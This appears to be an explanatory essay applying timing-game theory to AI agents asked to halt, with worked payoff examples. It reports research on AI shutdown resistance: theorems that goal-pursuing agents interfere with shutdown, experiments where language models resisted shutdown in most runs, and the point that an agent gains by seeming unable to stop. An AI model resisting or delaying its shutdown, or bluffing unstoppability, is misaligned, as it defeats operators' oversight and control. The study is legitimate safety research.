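# When Competing AI Agents Choose to Stop: Waiting Games, Rushes, Deadlines and Lateness Penalties

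## The problem of stopping when others may stop first

In a timing game, each of several players chooses when to make a single move, and the value of moving at a given time depends on whether the others have moved yet. Examples include two firms losing money in a shrinking market, each deciding when to leave, and two animals threatening each other over a territory, each deciding when to walk away. Biologists and economists have developed a good deal of theory about such games. In principle, it also applies to AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision), provided that each agent can stop and that its best time to stop depends on when the others stop.

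When each agent chooses the stopping date that suits it best, the result may not suit the group or the people who run the agents. An agent may keep running at a loss because its rival might give up soon, or it may stop early if stopping second is worse than stopping too soon. Anyone who wants several agents to stop therefore needs to predict when they will stop under the present terms, and to have some idea of which changes would move that date.

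### Two agents and one pool of work

Suppose that two AI agents, A and B, take paid jobs from the same pool. Their operator has asked both to halt but lets each choose when. An agent that halts gives up its access and cannot come back. While both run, they bid against each other for the same jobs, and the fees no longer cover the computing they use, so each loses c = 1 point an hour. (A point is one unit of whatever score the agent acts to raise.) Once one halts, the other has the pool to itself, collects the remaining gains, worth V = 10 points after all its costs, and then halts too. These two invented numbers are the base case from here on. In cases where the agents gain points while both run, g is the hourly gain.

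V, the prize for outlasting, is the difference between what the survivor gets and what the first agent to halt gets. If the remaining jobs were worth 14 points to the survivor, and the operator moved the first agent to halt onto other work worth 4 points, V would still be 10.

The set-up closely resembles the market-exit example that Steg (2018) used to illustrate a general theory in *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*. In that example, two firms share a market that may not support both, and each would like the other to leave so that it can earn monopoly profits.

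An agent's stopping time is when it irreversibly halts. If agent A halts at hour 3 and agent B works through the remaining jobs until hour 8, the first stop is at hour 3 and the full halt is at hour 8. The first stop matters to an operator who cares about the wasteful bidding, while the full halt matters to one who needs every agent off.

Three payoffs describe the game at any hour t:

- The leader payoff L(t) is what an agent gets if it is the first to stop. Here L(t) = −ct, so an agent that halts first at hour 3 ends with −3.
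- The follower payoff F(t) is what an agent gets if its rival stops first, at hour t, and it then responds as well as it can. Here F(t) = V − ct, which at hour 3 is 7.
- The joint payoff B(t) is what each gets if both stop together. Nobody is left to collect the prize, so B(t) = −ct, again −3 at hour 3.

Modellers can choose how to treat ties. Steg's exit example uses the same rule as here, so stopping together is worth exactly as much as stopping first. Park and Smith (2008), in *Caller Number Five and related timing games*, instead let players who stop together share the rewards equally, which would make B(t) = 5 − t. The choice hardly matters when exact ties are unlikely, but it matters a lot when something such as a deadline makes both agents stop at the same moment.

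A few pairs of plans show how the payoffs work. Each plan is to halt at a set hour if the other agent is still running.

| A plans to halt at hour | B plans to halt at hour | First stop | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | −3 | 7 |
| 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 | −7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| 12 | 15 | 12 | −12 | −2 |

Unless they tie, the two agents together end with 10 − 2t points, where t is the hour of the first stop. Each hour of delay reduces their total by two points, and after hour 10 even the winner ends below zero. The best joint outcome is for one agent, either one, to stop immediately.

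### What counts as a prediction

Game theorists predict behaviour by looking for an equilibrium, a set of plans from which no agent gains by changing its own plan alone. If both agents plan to halt at hour 5, they are not in equilibrium, because either could wait a moment longer and get roughly 5 points instead of −5. An equilibrium does exist if A plans to halt at hour 0 and B is ready to run for 12 hours. A gets nothing, but to outlast B it would have to lose 12 points for a prize of 10, and B already gets the most it can.

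B stopping at once instead of A is also an equilibrium. A and B are identical, so their payoffs don't determine which should stop first. Steg describes this as an unresolved strategic conflict, because equilibria with fixed stopping dates usually give the players unequal payoffs, depending on roles that must be assigned before the game begins.

Theorists therefore also study mixed strategies, which pick the stopping time at random from a stated distribution. The distribution is written G(t), the probability that the agent has stopped by hour t if its rival has not stopped first. Suppose A rolls a die at the end of every hour and stops on a six. Its chance of having stopped by the end of the third hour is G(3) = 1 − (5/6)³, or about 42%. Its stopping hazard, the chance per hour that it stops given that it has not yet stopped, is one in six however long the contest has lasted. In continuous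 time the hazard is G′(t)/(1 − G(t)). The hazard is often more useful than G(t), because an agent's decision whether to run for another hour depends on the chance that its rival stops in that hour. Estimates of hold-out times come from calculating how large the hazard must be for neither agent to gain by changing its plan.

All this assumes that an agent sees its rival stop and can react. Theorists call such a game "noisy", and an example is two agents that reconsider every few minutes with a live view of each other. In a "silent" game, each player commits to a stopping date at the outset and keeps to it whatever the other does, as when two agents have scheduled shutdown jobs that neither can cancel. Results for one kind of game do not automatically hold for the other. In the base case, the agents see each other's stops immediately. When they do not, the time between a stop and the rival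 learning of it is called the detection lag.

### Holding out, rushing to stop, rushing to act

In the base case F(t) exceeds L(t) by 10 points at every hour, so each agent prefers that the other stop first. A timing game with this property is a war of attrition. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) gives the standard conditions: following yields more than leading or tying, and the return to leading falls over time. Each agent can be expected to hold out, running at a loss because its rival may stop in the next hour.

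The incentives change if each agent earns g = 1 point an hour while both run, and the operator gives a 10-point bonus to the first agent that halts, then immediately closes the pool. An agent that halts first at hour t gets L(t) = 10 + t, and the other gets F(t) = t. Both agents want the game to last, but each wants to be the one to end it. If A expects B to halt at hour 6, A does better to halt just before, for nearly 16 points instead of 6. B can reason in the same way, so their planned stopping times get earlier. This is a preemption game, in which L exceeds F and the agents rush to stop first.

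People also use "rush" to mean hurrying to act before a deadline. Suppose the operator announces that it will cut off both agents at hour 8. Each may then spend hour 7 grabbing jobs, or signing contracts that will outlast it, because it can't do so after the cutoff. The agents move their work earlier but don't change when they stop, and a single agent with no rival might do the same. If both agents want the same jobs, each has a second reason to hurry, since whoever takes a job first keeps it.

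These behaviours are easy to mix up in an activity log. A burst of work late in the day could come from an agent that means to outlast its rival or from one that will halt exactly on time. An agent that halts early has conceded if the game is a war of attrition, but has won if it is a preemption game. To tell the behaviours apart, an observer needs to know what the agent would have received if its rival had stopped first, and whether the agent is bringing forward its halt or some other act.

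### Where the theory comes from

Park and Smith trace timing games with a first-mover advantage to the military study of duels, in which two opponents approach each other and choose when to fire. The RAND Corporation took up the subject at a conference in 1949. The war of attrition came from biology. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) asked how animals settle contests in which neither touches the other and the one that continues longer wins. He showed that no fixed persistence time could be stable in a population, because animals that persisted slightly longer would beat it or, if the fixed time was very long, animals that gave up at once would do better. Persistence should therefore vary widely, either because each animal varies or because different animals have different fixed habits. The one relevant animal study he could cite, on Siamese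 fighting fish, found that contests did vary widely in length and that eventual winners and losers behaved alike until close to the end.

Maynard Smith also found that contestants can settle a contest without a long wait if both can see some difference between them, such as which one arrived first. "The later arrival retreats at once" can then be a stable rule, even when arriving first confers no advantage in the contest. In the base case, the rule could be that the agent with the higher serial number halts immediately. This rule is stable only if the other agent would otherwise run for more than ten hours.

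*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) models firms that choose when to adopt an innovation. With two firms, the threat that the other will adopt first can bring adoption forward until going first is worth no more than going second. But if the gain from preempting is small enough, it is an equilibrium for both firms to adopt late.

Theorists often say that a player "stops" when it makes its one irreversible move, whatever that move is, which can mislead readers interested in AI agents. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, the move is adopting a technology, so their result concerns a rush to act. It applies to a rush to halt only if agents gain by halting first.

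These games can also have more than two players. Park and Smith let rewards depend on a player's rank in the stopping order. Sometimes a middle rank is best, as when a radio station gives a prize to the fifth caller. Their players stop gradually for a while, and then several stop at once. Anderson, Smith and Park (2017), in *Rushes in Large Timing Games*, proved a similar result for a very large population. If payoffs are highest for those who stop neither among the first nor among the last, every equilibrium contains a sudden rush. That possibility is relevant to an operator with hundreds of agents, though both results concern abstract players.

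### How little of it concerns AI agents

The closest recent papers study firms, states or unspecified players rather than AI agents. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is the nearest match to agents that halt for good. It models two firms that advance a dangerous technology until each irreversibly stops. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets each firm choose its speed at every moment. A paused firm can therefore start again, so its rival can rely on a pause much less than on a halt. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) treats the race to artificial general intelligence as a preemption game between states or firms, but the players choose when to deploy a system, which is close to the opposite of halting one. In *A Reverse War of Attrition* (Stańczak and Struski, 2026), waiting is profitable and the last to move incurs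 a penalty. The paper names an unused allocation of AI computing as a possible application, but works out the theory for shop prices and machine maintenance.

Experiments with AI agents are scarcer still, and searches of recent preprints found none that put them in a halting game and recorded when they stopped. The nearest measurement comes from *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), in which agents built on large language models chose between war and peace over repeated periods. The wars that occurred came early. In the baseline games that ended in war, fighting began after an average of 0.02 peaceful periods. When the agents could communicate, 34 games ended in war, 33 of them in the first period. When the agents were told that the game would last exactly ten periods, 60 of 80 games went to war in the first. These results give some reason to doubt that a known end date must bring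 a last-minute rush. But attacking a rival differs from switching oneself off, and the results are weak evidence of how long an agent would keep going at a loss.

The proofs rest on assumptions that AI agents may not meet. Maynard Smith thought that game theory suited animals better than people in one respect, because reproductive success puts every outcome on a single scale, while nobody knows how to weigh a person's money against injury. AI agents fall somewhere in between, because an operator can specify the score but has to observe an agent to learn whether its choices follow it. The usual mixed equilibrium also assumes that each agent draws its stopping time independently, but two copies of one model, given the same prompt, might choose the same time.

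An operator who wants to wind down competing agents first has to identify which game they are playing, by comparing what an agent gets when it stops first with what it gets when its rival does. This matters because a payment for early stopping that shortens a war of attrition could set off a rush in a preemption game. The operator can then use the payoffs to predict when the first agent will stop and when all of them will have stopped. If those times are too late or too close together, the operator can change the terms through deadlines, charges, payments or what the agents can see of one another, and predict again. Finally, the operator has to run real agents under the old and new terms and record when they stop. Until someone does this, every predicted stopping time for an AI agent is a hypothesis based on proofs about other kinds of player.

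## Finding out which game the agents are in

Comparing L with F is useful to an operator only if the agents care when they stop, so the diagnosis should start by checking this. One rough test is to ask how many points an agent would give up to move its own stop or its rival's by an hour. An agent that would give up none is not playing a timing game, even if its activity log looks like a contest.

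### Agents with no stake in the date

Suppose that A and B both act to raise their combined score instead of their own. In the base case, that total is 10 − 2t if either one halts at hour t. L and F are then the same curve, so neither agent gains by outlasting the other. They still need to coordinate, because if both halt at hour 0, nobody collects the prize and the total is 0. Any rule that picks one of them to halt, such as the one with the higher serial number, solves this problem, and neither has a reason to break the rule.

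Two copies of one model don't necessarily try to maximise their combined points. If each maximises its own points, they are in the same contest as two strangers. To test whether agent A is pursuing the combined total, an operator could offer it a choice that makes it lose one point and gives agent B two. An agent pursuing that total should accept.

An agent could also lack a stake because it doesn't care how long it runs. Most agents that pursue a goal would care, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved theorems about the consequences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the main one. An agent faces a shutdown button that someone may press, and it can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make a press more likely. The agent reliably acts to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers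 what it expects after a press. Most of the theorem's assumptions are familiar from decision theory, such as transitive preferences and planning by working backwards from later choices. A more contested assumption is that the agent cares only about what results, not about whether it has interfered with the button.

As *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) summarises it, Thornley also showed that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how people might halt AI agents, patience can strengthen an agent's incentive to interfere with its shutdown, and the agent may do so even at some loss to itself. If an agent expects 6 more points from running and none after a halt, cutting the chance of a halt from 50%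 to 20% is worth 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 points to it. Thornley's proofs concern one abstract agent and its own shutdown, but an agent with that much to gain from continuing to run has the same kind of motive to outlast a rival.

### Thornley's proposal and its critics

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to which the theorems don't apply. The theorems all assume complete preferences, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley would instead give agents Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is the agent's whole run up to shutdown. A POST agent prefers some 8-hour runs to other 8-hour runs but has no preference between any 8-hour run and any 3-hour run. This differs from indifference, because adding one point to the longer run would make an indifferent agent prefer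 it, while a POST agent would still have no preference. In practice the agent picks a length at random and then does as well as it can within that length.

Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies a rule called Neutrality+. Under this rule, if options X and Y could each lead to the same set of run lengths, the agent chooses X over Y whenever the sum of u(X | l) over those lengths is greater than the sum of u(Y | l), where u(X | l) is the expected utility of X if the run lasts l hours. The sums are not weighted by the probabilities of the lengths.

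Suppose a run is equally likely to last 3 hours, worth 3 points, or 8 hours, worth 8. The agent can give up one point to raise the chance of the longer run to 90%. An agent that maximises expected score gives up the point, because its expected score rises from 5.5 to 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.5. A Neutrality+ agent compares the unweighted sums, 3 + 8 = 11 and 2 + 7 = 9, and keeps its point.

In the base case, such an agent would not hold out longer if V rose from 10 to 100. Nor would it stop sooner to avoid a lateness charge, because the charge only changes how runs of different lengths compare. It could still care when its rival stops. Among its own 8-hour runs, it would prefer those in which B stopped at hour 1, so it might well spend effort on driving B out. Both points follow from the definitions, not from an experiment.

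The training has some experimental support. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect coins in small grid mazes, each containing a button that delayed shutdown and so lengthened the run. An agent repeated the same maze without remembering its earlier runs, and earned less for choosing a length it had already chosen in more than an equal share of those runs. The reward was multiplied by λ raised to the power a − (i − 1)/k, where i is the number of the current run, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, and k is the number of available lengths. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that had chosen the long run twice would get 0.9 times the usual reward for choosing it a third time, and about 1.11 times for switching.

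On 200 mazes unseen in training, agents trained with two standard algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, where 1 is an even split between two lengths. They scored 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness, the fraction of the available coins they collected given the length they had chosen. A language model choosing among five written options scored 0.96 for neutrality and 1.0 for usefulness. All of these agents were tested in toy tasks with no rival.

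Thorstad objects that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A request gives an agent that cares what people want a reason to stop, because it suggests that running on could end badly, and the agent may also value obeying for its own sake. He cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models, all since superseded, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, telling three leading models exactly how to comply removed the resistance. An operator who sees an agent run on should therefore check that it understood the request before concluding that it has a stake in when it stops.

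The objection helps less in the base case, where the operator has asked both agents to halt and left the time to them. An agent that halts at hour 12 has obeyed as fully as one that halts at hour 0. The request would determine when the agents should halt only if the operator named a time or made clear that earlier is better.

Thorstad also objects that neutrality reduces performance. A fully neutral agent that could extend its run from two steps to five would still take the short run half the time, however many more coins the long one offered. He compares the agent to a tax-dodger who reasons that, jailed or not, he will be better off for not having paid, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. Cullen and colleagues accept that total coins would be closer to what people mean by usefulness. But an agent that did well on that measure would have to prefer longer runs, and they regard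 that preference as the source of resistance to shutdown. The neutral agent is designed to ignore its influence over the length of its run. This does reduce performance, and whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely resistance would be without neutrality, which Thorstad thinks nobody has shown. The loss probably matters less when an operator is winding agents down anyway, but the operator may still have to end the run, because an agent that chooses its length at random won't necessarily stop early.

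Benavoli and colleagues propose a different remedy. They would give the shutdown instruction lexical priority, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh disobeying it. An agent built this way would have nothing to gain by disobeying an order to halt by hour 3. If it were instead allowed to halt whenever it liked, it would again be competing with the other agents over when to stop.

### Writing down the three payoffs

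If the agents do have a stake, four facts are enough to write down L, F and B for a simple two-agent case:

- What running pays. Call it r points an hour while both run, so r is −c if running costs and g if it earns.
- What the sole survivor gets from the remaining work, after its own costs. Call it S, which is 10 in the base case.
- What the last to stop suffers, a lump charge Λ.
- Whether a stopped agent still bears the others' risk. Call D the loss that each exposed agent can expect from the survivor's remaining run, for example because an accident would cost both of them points.

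If S exceeds D, the survivor keeps running and its payoff is F(t) = rt + S − Λ − D. The agent that halted first gets L(t) = rt − D if it is still exposed, and L(t) = rt if halting ended its exposure. L also includes any payment for halting first. If D exceeds S, the survivor does better to halt immediately after its rival, and neither payoff includes S or D. If the agents tie, B(t) is rt, minus the charge if the operator's rules apply it to ties.

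The last of the four facts, whether a halted agent is still exposed to the risk, is easy to overlook. Let D be 4 in the base case, with no charge. If a halted agent is safe, following beats leading by 6 points. If it is still exposed, the risk lowers both payoffs equally and the difference returns to 10. Halting then no longer protects an agent, so each has more reason to hold out for the prize.

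*Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (Riedel and Steg, 2014) offers a check on the arithmetic. A follower that still has a choice can usually stop immediately too, so F should normally be at least as large as B. If F is smaller, the operator has either left out one of the follower's options or written rules that reward stopping together, which give the agents a reason to coordinate.

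### Reading the curves

When F exceeds L, a costly standoff follows only if waiting costs the agents something. If waiting is free, neither has a reason to stop yet. *Quick or Persistent?* (Steg and Thijssen, 2015) models two firms that earn nothing while they share a market. Either can pay to move to a new market, which leaves each firm with a monopoly. The monopoly profits in both markets fluctuate. When the new market is worth much more than the old one, both firms rush to move. When the new market is worth moving to but staying behind is better still, each firm waits, at a cost, for the other to move. When the new market is poor enough, waiting costs nothing and neither firm moves. Agents that earn g = 1 an hour while competing for a survivor's prize are in a position similar to this last case, since F exceeds L but both keep running.

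The curves can also cross. Suppose the remaining jobs lose value as clients leave and are worth 10 − 2t to a survivor, while the first agent to halt gets other work worth 4. With c = 1, L(t) = 4 − t and F(t) = 10 − 3t. Following is better until hour 3, when both are worth 1 point, and leading is better after that. Steg and Thijssen find that if everyone knows the curves in advance and the game enters a waiting phase, an agent stops during that phase. If the values move at random, there is always some chance that neither agent stops while waiting and a rush ends the game instead. The possible rush also makes it worth stopping earlier in the waiting phase.

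A rush is not inevitable just because L is above F. Steg considers equilibria in which both players have equal prospects throughout, in games where a tie is never better than leading or following. He proves that neither player can then expect more than they would get by stopping at the best moment and receiving the smaller of L and F. Suppose that in the earlier preemption game, where running earned 1 point an hour and the first agent to halt got a 10-point bonus, the pool closes at hour 12 in any case and a tie forfeits the bonus. The smaller payoff is F(t) = t, which reaches 12 at most. L(t) = 10 + t passes 12 at hour 2, so the agents cannot both wait beyond then. But if the game can last only two hours, the smaller payoff reaches 2 at most, while halting immediately is worth 10, so the rush comes at hour 0.

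If the bonus is instead 2 points and lapses after hour 3, L still exceeds F for three hours. But L never passes 5 in that time, while waiting until hour 12 is worth 12 to each agent. Both can wait in equilibrium. They could also rush if each expected the other to, so the payoffs do not determine the outcome.

In a rush, both agents may stop at the same moment. Continuous-time models have trouble describing such ties because there is no "next moment" in which to respond. Riedel and Steg extend a device of Fudenberg and Tirole's that treats the players as if they were repeatedly grabbing at a dollar, each with probability α per attempt, until at least one succeeds. For identical players, Steg and Thijssen give α = (L − F)/(L − B), where L, F and B are the payoffs from leading, following and tying. If these are 10, 4 and 1, α is 2/3 and the chance of a tie, α/(2 − α), is one half. This risk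 matters to an operator who needs one agent to keep running, because a tie stops both.

### When the reward depends on rank

With three or more agents, some can stop between the first and the last. Park and Smith model this with rewards that depend on the order in which players stop, when players cannot see one another stop. If rewards rise with rank, so that later stoppers get more, the game is a war of attrition. If rewards fall with rank and delay also reduces payoffs, everyone stops at once. If rewards rise and then fall, the game combines both patterns.

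In their three-player example, only the player who stops second wins a prize. If the prize is 10 points and each player loses 1 point per hour of waiting, there are two symmetric equilibria. In one, all three stop immediately and expect a third of the prize each. In the other, they stop gradually for 3.75 hours, by which time each has stopped with probability one quarter, and then everyone left stops together. Without that final rush, the gradual phase could have lasted 5 hours. The rush comes earlier because, if it came at hour 5, a player would do better to stop just before the others than to stop with them and share the prize.

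If the first and last ranks are worth 10 each and the middle one is worth nothing, the order reverses and the rush comes first. Each player stops at hour 0 with probability three quarters, and any who remain drop out gradually until hour 3.75.

A bump in the rewards does not always produce a rush. In a four-player example, the last to stop gets 10, the second gets some other prize and the remaining ranks get nothing. If the second-place prize is no more than 10, the players behave as in an ordinary war of attrition, since no player can be sure of coming second. Between 10 and about 27, there is an equilibrium in which they wait, then rush, then wait again. The proofs cover identical players who commit to their stopping dates in advance. Park and Smith argue that rushes still cut waiting short when players can see one another stop, but many more equilibria then become possible.

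### Four ways to hand out ten points

The table compares four ways an operator can reward the same two agents, each with 10 points at stake. In the bonus and charge schemes, the operator closes the pool at the first stop, so the survivor collects nothing more. If the agents tie, neither gets a bonus and both incur any charge. Under equal shares, the survivor finishes the jobs and the two agents split the 10 points. The payoffs are for a first stop at hour 3, with an agent losing 1 point for each hour it runs. The last column applies when the pool will in any case close at a known hour, such as hour 12.

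| Scheme | L(3) | F(3) | B(3) | If running costs 1 an hour | If running earns 1 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivor takes all | −3 | 7 | −3 | Each holds out at a loss | Neither stops before the pool closes |
| Bonus for the first stop | 7 | −3 | −3 | Rush to stop at once | Rush to stop at once |
| Charge for the last stop | −3 | −13 | −13 | Rush to stop at once | Rush to stop at once |
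| Equal shares of a pooled reward | 2 | 2 | −3 | One should stop at once; they must agree which | Both run on, and one stops just before the pool closes |

The bonus and the charge open the same 10-point gap between L and F, so the diagnosis is the same, although the charge leaves the agents worse off. Equal shares remove the contest much as a common goal does, even for agents that care only about their own points. The effect of a survivor's prize also depends on the running rate. It leads to a standoff that loses both agents points when running loses points, but when running earns points, both agents are content to keep working. These predictions are derived from the payoffs, not from observing agents.

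### One wrong payoff

To write down L and F, the operator needs some figures that depend on how an agent's score values things, which the operator cannot see directly. In the earlier case, the remaining jobs are worth 14 points to the survivor, and the first agent to halt moves to a post that the operator values at 4. The operator has only one such post and expects a standoff. But if the agent's score credits the post at 16, then L(t) = 16 − t and F(t) = 14 − t, and both agents rush to halt. Adding a reward for early stopping would then be unnecessary, because the agents would halt early anyway, and it would make a tie more likely.

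The rule for assigning the post matters as much as its value. If the other agent also received a post worth 16 whenever it halted, F would rise to 30 − t. Following would then beat leading by 14 points, and the standoff would return.

An operator can work out in advance how wrong each figure would have to be to change the sign of F − L. With one post and the operator's own estimates, the post would have to be worth more than 14 points instead of 4, or the remaining jobs less than 4 instead of 14. An error that large is unlikely in a price list, but more likely in a guess about how a trained agent values being moved to other work.

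## How long agents hold out for the others to stop

Once an operator knows that agents score more by stopping after the others than by stopping first, and that they lose points while they wait, the operator can use the same payoffs to forecast how long the standoff will last.

### The hourly cost and the rival's hazard

Suppose that A and B have both been running for some hours in the base case, and A is considering whether to run for another short time dt. This costs A c·dt points. If B's stopping hazard is λ, B stops during that time with probability λ·dt, and A then gains the prize V. A does better to run on if λV is greater than c, and to stop if λV is less. It is willing to pick its stopping time at random only if the two are equal:

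c = λV, so λ = c/V.

A's hazard must likewise make B indifferent. In the lecture notes *Wars of Attrition*, Levin (2004) gives this derivation for any two players whose prizes are common knowledge. With c = 1 and V = 10, each agent's hazard is 0.1 an hour. If B's hazard were 0.15, A would gain an expected 1.5 points an hour by running and lose only 1, so A would never stop, and B would then do better to stop immediately. If B's hazard were 0.05, A would stop immediately and B would have no reason to stop.

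With a constant hazard of 0.1 an hour, G(t) = 1 − e^(−0.1t), so each agent would run for 10 hours on average if its rival never stopped. Because either agent can stop first, their hazards add up to 0.2 an hour, and the contest lasts 5 hours on average. Half of all contests end within about 3.5 hours, but there is a 13.5% chance (e⁻²) that both agents are still running after 10 hours and a 5% chance that they are still running after 15.

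Two agents that each run for five hours and lose 1 point an hour lose 10 points between them, which is the whole prize. On average, an agent therefore gains nothing and would do as well by stopping at hour 0. Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, consider this an unsatisfactory feature of Maynard Smith's original solution. It is also bad for an operator who pays for the computing.

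The hours already spent waiting don't change the expected wait. If both agents are still running at hour 10, the expected wait for the first stop is another 5 hours, because each agent compares only the next hour's cost with the next hour's chance of winning. Scaling c and V by the same factor doesn't change the wait either. If both double, the hazard stays at 0.1.

Some changes that look minor do affect the wait. In the earlier example, where the expected accident loss is 4 points, if agents that have stopped are still exposed to the risk, the prize for outlasting the others rises from 6 points to 10. This lengthens the mean time to the first stop from 3 hours to 5.

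When payoffs change over time in a known way, the same reasoning gives a rival's hazard of −L′(t)/(F(t) − L(t)), where L′(t) is the rate at which the leader payoff changes. In the earlier case, L(t) = 4 − t and F(t) = 10 − 3t, so the hazard is 1/(6 − 2t). It starts at 0.17 an hour, reaches 0.5 at hour 2 and grows without limit as hour 3 approaches. One agent is therefore certain to stop before the curves cross at hour 3.

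### Equilibria in which one agent stops at once

The game has other equilibria besides the mixed strategy. As in the opening example, either agent can halt at hour 0 because it expects the other to run for more than ten hours.

There are also equilibria in between. Suppose A stops at hour 0 with probability 40% and, if it doesn't, each agent then stops with a hazard of 0.1 per hour. A's expected payoff is still zero, B's is 4 points, and the mean time to the first stop falls from 5 hours to 3. Any other probability from 0 to 100% would also work. But the agents can't both have a chance of stopping at hour 0, because each would then gain by waiting a moment to see whether the other had stopped.

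*The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* covers pure and mixed equilibria for two players who may differ and whose payoffs change predictably over time. With no time limit, an operator cannot use this theory alone to predict whether there will be no wait or an average wait of five hours.

A known limit on one agent can lead it to stop immediately. Suppose that A's computing budget runs out after 6 hours, B's does not, and both agents know this. Near hour 6, B would certainly wait for A to drop out. A gains nothing by running through those last minutes, so it would stop before them, which gives B a reason to wait through the minutes before that. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so A stops at hour 0. Levin uses similar reasoning to rule out any equilibrium in which two players fight for a while and one is certain to drop out at a set time. A limit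 that stops both agents at the same hour has a different effect.

### When one agent values the prize more

If the prize is worth 10 points to A and only 5 to B, the mixed equilibrium requires each agent's hazard to keep the other indifferent between stopping and waiting, so B's hazard is 1/10 and A's is 1/5. A therefore stops at twice B's rate and loses two out of three contests, although it has more to gain from winning.

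This happens because each agent's hazard depends on its rival's prize, not its own. If the operator raised A's prize from 10 to 20, A would behave as before. B's hazard would fall to 0.05, because a smaller chance of winning would now be enough to keep A in. A would then lose four contests out of five.

Few theorists seem to believe this prediction. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, calls the equilibrium "quirky", and Gieczewski (2023), in *Evolving Wars of Attrition*, calls the result implausible. Levin suggests it might be more realistic for the player with the smaller prize to drop out at once.

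One way to get that answer is to add a small chance that an agent never stops, perhaps because of a fault or because it misread the request. Suppose that this chance is 1% for each agent, and that neither can tell whether the other is such an agent. An ordinary agent is willing to keep running only while its rival might still be an ordinary one that will give up. All the ordinary A agents and all the ordinary B agents must therefore have stopped by the same hour. At a hazard of 0.2, A would take 23 hours to reach the point where only the 1% remain. At 0.1, B would take 46. B has to make up the difference by stopping at hour 0, and Levin's formula gives the probability:

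1 − 0.01 × 0.01^(−0.1/0.2) = 0.9.

So B halts immediately 90% of the time. If the chance of an unstoppable agent were one in ten thousand instead of one in a hundred, B would do so 99% of the time. This is now the only equilibrium, and the agent with less to gain is more likely to lose, as one would expect.

If both prizes are worth 10, the same 1% chance that an agent is unstoppable barely changes the original forecast. Neither agent stops at hour 0, and each then stops with a hazard of 0.1 per hour until hour 46, after which only unstoppable agents remain. The c/V estimate is therefore most believable for agents that are alike in every way that matters to the contest.

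An agent's reputation for never stopping can matter as much as the prize. If both prizes are worth 10, but A has a 1% chance of being unstoppable and B has only a 0.1% chance, B stops immediately 90% of the time. An agent therefore gains a lot by making its rival slightly more suspicious that it will never stop, so operators have a reason to check any claim one agent makes to another about being unable to stop.

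### When each agent knows only its own prize

Agents may not know what the prize is worth to each other. Suppose that each agent's prize is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 points, and that each knows its own figure and only the range of its rival's. The average is still 10. Instead of choosing a stopping time at random, each agent can now follow a fixed rule that assigns a later time to a larger prize. Nalebuff and Riley work out this rule for evenly spread values. Rescaled to a range of 0 to 20 and a cost of 1 point an hour, it is

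T(v) = −v − 20 ln(1 − v/20),

where v is the agent's own prize. An agent with 5 points at stake holds out for about 45 minutes, one with 10 points for 3.9 hours, and one with 15 points for 12.7 hours.

The agent with the larger prize always wins under this rule. The first agent stops after 3.3 hours on average, by which time the two have lost a combined 6.7 points. The winner's prize averages 13.3 points, so the combined losses equal half its value. Uncertainty helps here because agents with little to gain stop early.

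To an observer who doesn't know the prizes, the stopping times still look random, but in a different pattern. For an agent to stop at a given moment, its rival's hazard at that moment must equal 1/v, where v is the agent's own prize. Agents with small prizes leave first, so the hazard starts high, falls to 0.1 at 3.9 hours and then drifts down towards 0.05. An operator with logs from many contests could look for a falling hazard as a sign of private values, though a mixture of quick and slow agents would produce a similar pattern for other reasons.

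Even when each agent's prize value is private, more than one equilibrium is possible. Nalebuff and Riley show that when the agents differ in some visible way, even one unrelated to the prize, there is a continuous range of equilibria in which one class is aggressive and the other passive. In one of these, a passive agent with a prize of 10 stops at the same time as an aggressive agent with a prize of 2. The passive agent still wins about 18% of contests, those in which its prize is large enough relative to its rival's. Nalebuff and Riley suggest that this could explain pecking orders in animals, including why a lower-ranked animal occasionally seriously challenges a higher-ranked one. Different model names would be enough to support such a convention between two agents, if the agents had some way to arrive at it.

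Here too, a small chance that an agent never concedes leaves only one equilibrium. If both prizes come from the same range, both agents follow the same rule in that equilibrium. For prizes from different ranges, Myatt calls A the stronger agent if A's chance of having a prize above x, divided by B's chance, grows without limit as x rises. If A is stronger, then as the chance of an agent that never concedes shrinks towards zero, B almost always exits at the start, even when its actual prize is larger than A's. The outcome depends on what each agent could have expected of the other beforehand, even though each knows its own prize.

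Myatt gets the same result from two other small changes to the game, so it is less likely to depend on one assumption. His examples show that the weaker-looking player exits instantly only when the chance is very small. When it is larger, that player exits quickly but not instantly, and players who look nearly equal still fight. An operator could therefore decide which of two agents stops first, without changing either one's payoffs, by describing one to the other as more valuable or more determined.

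### More agents than places

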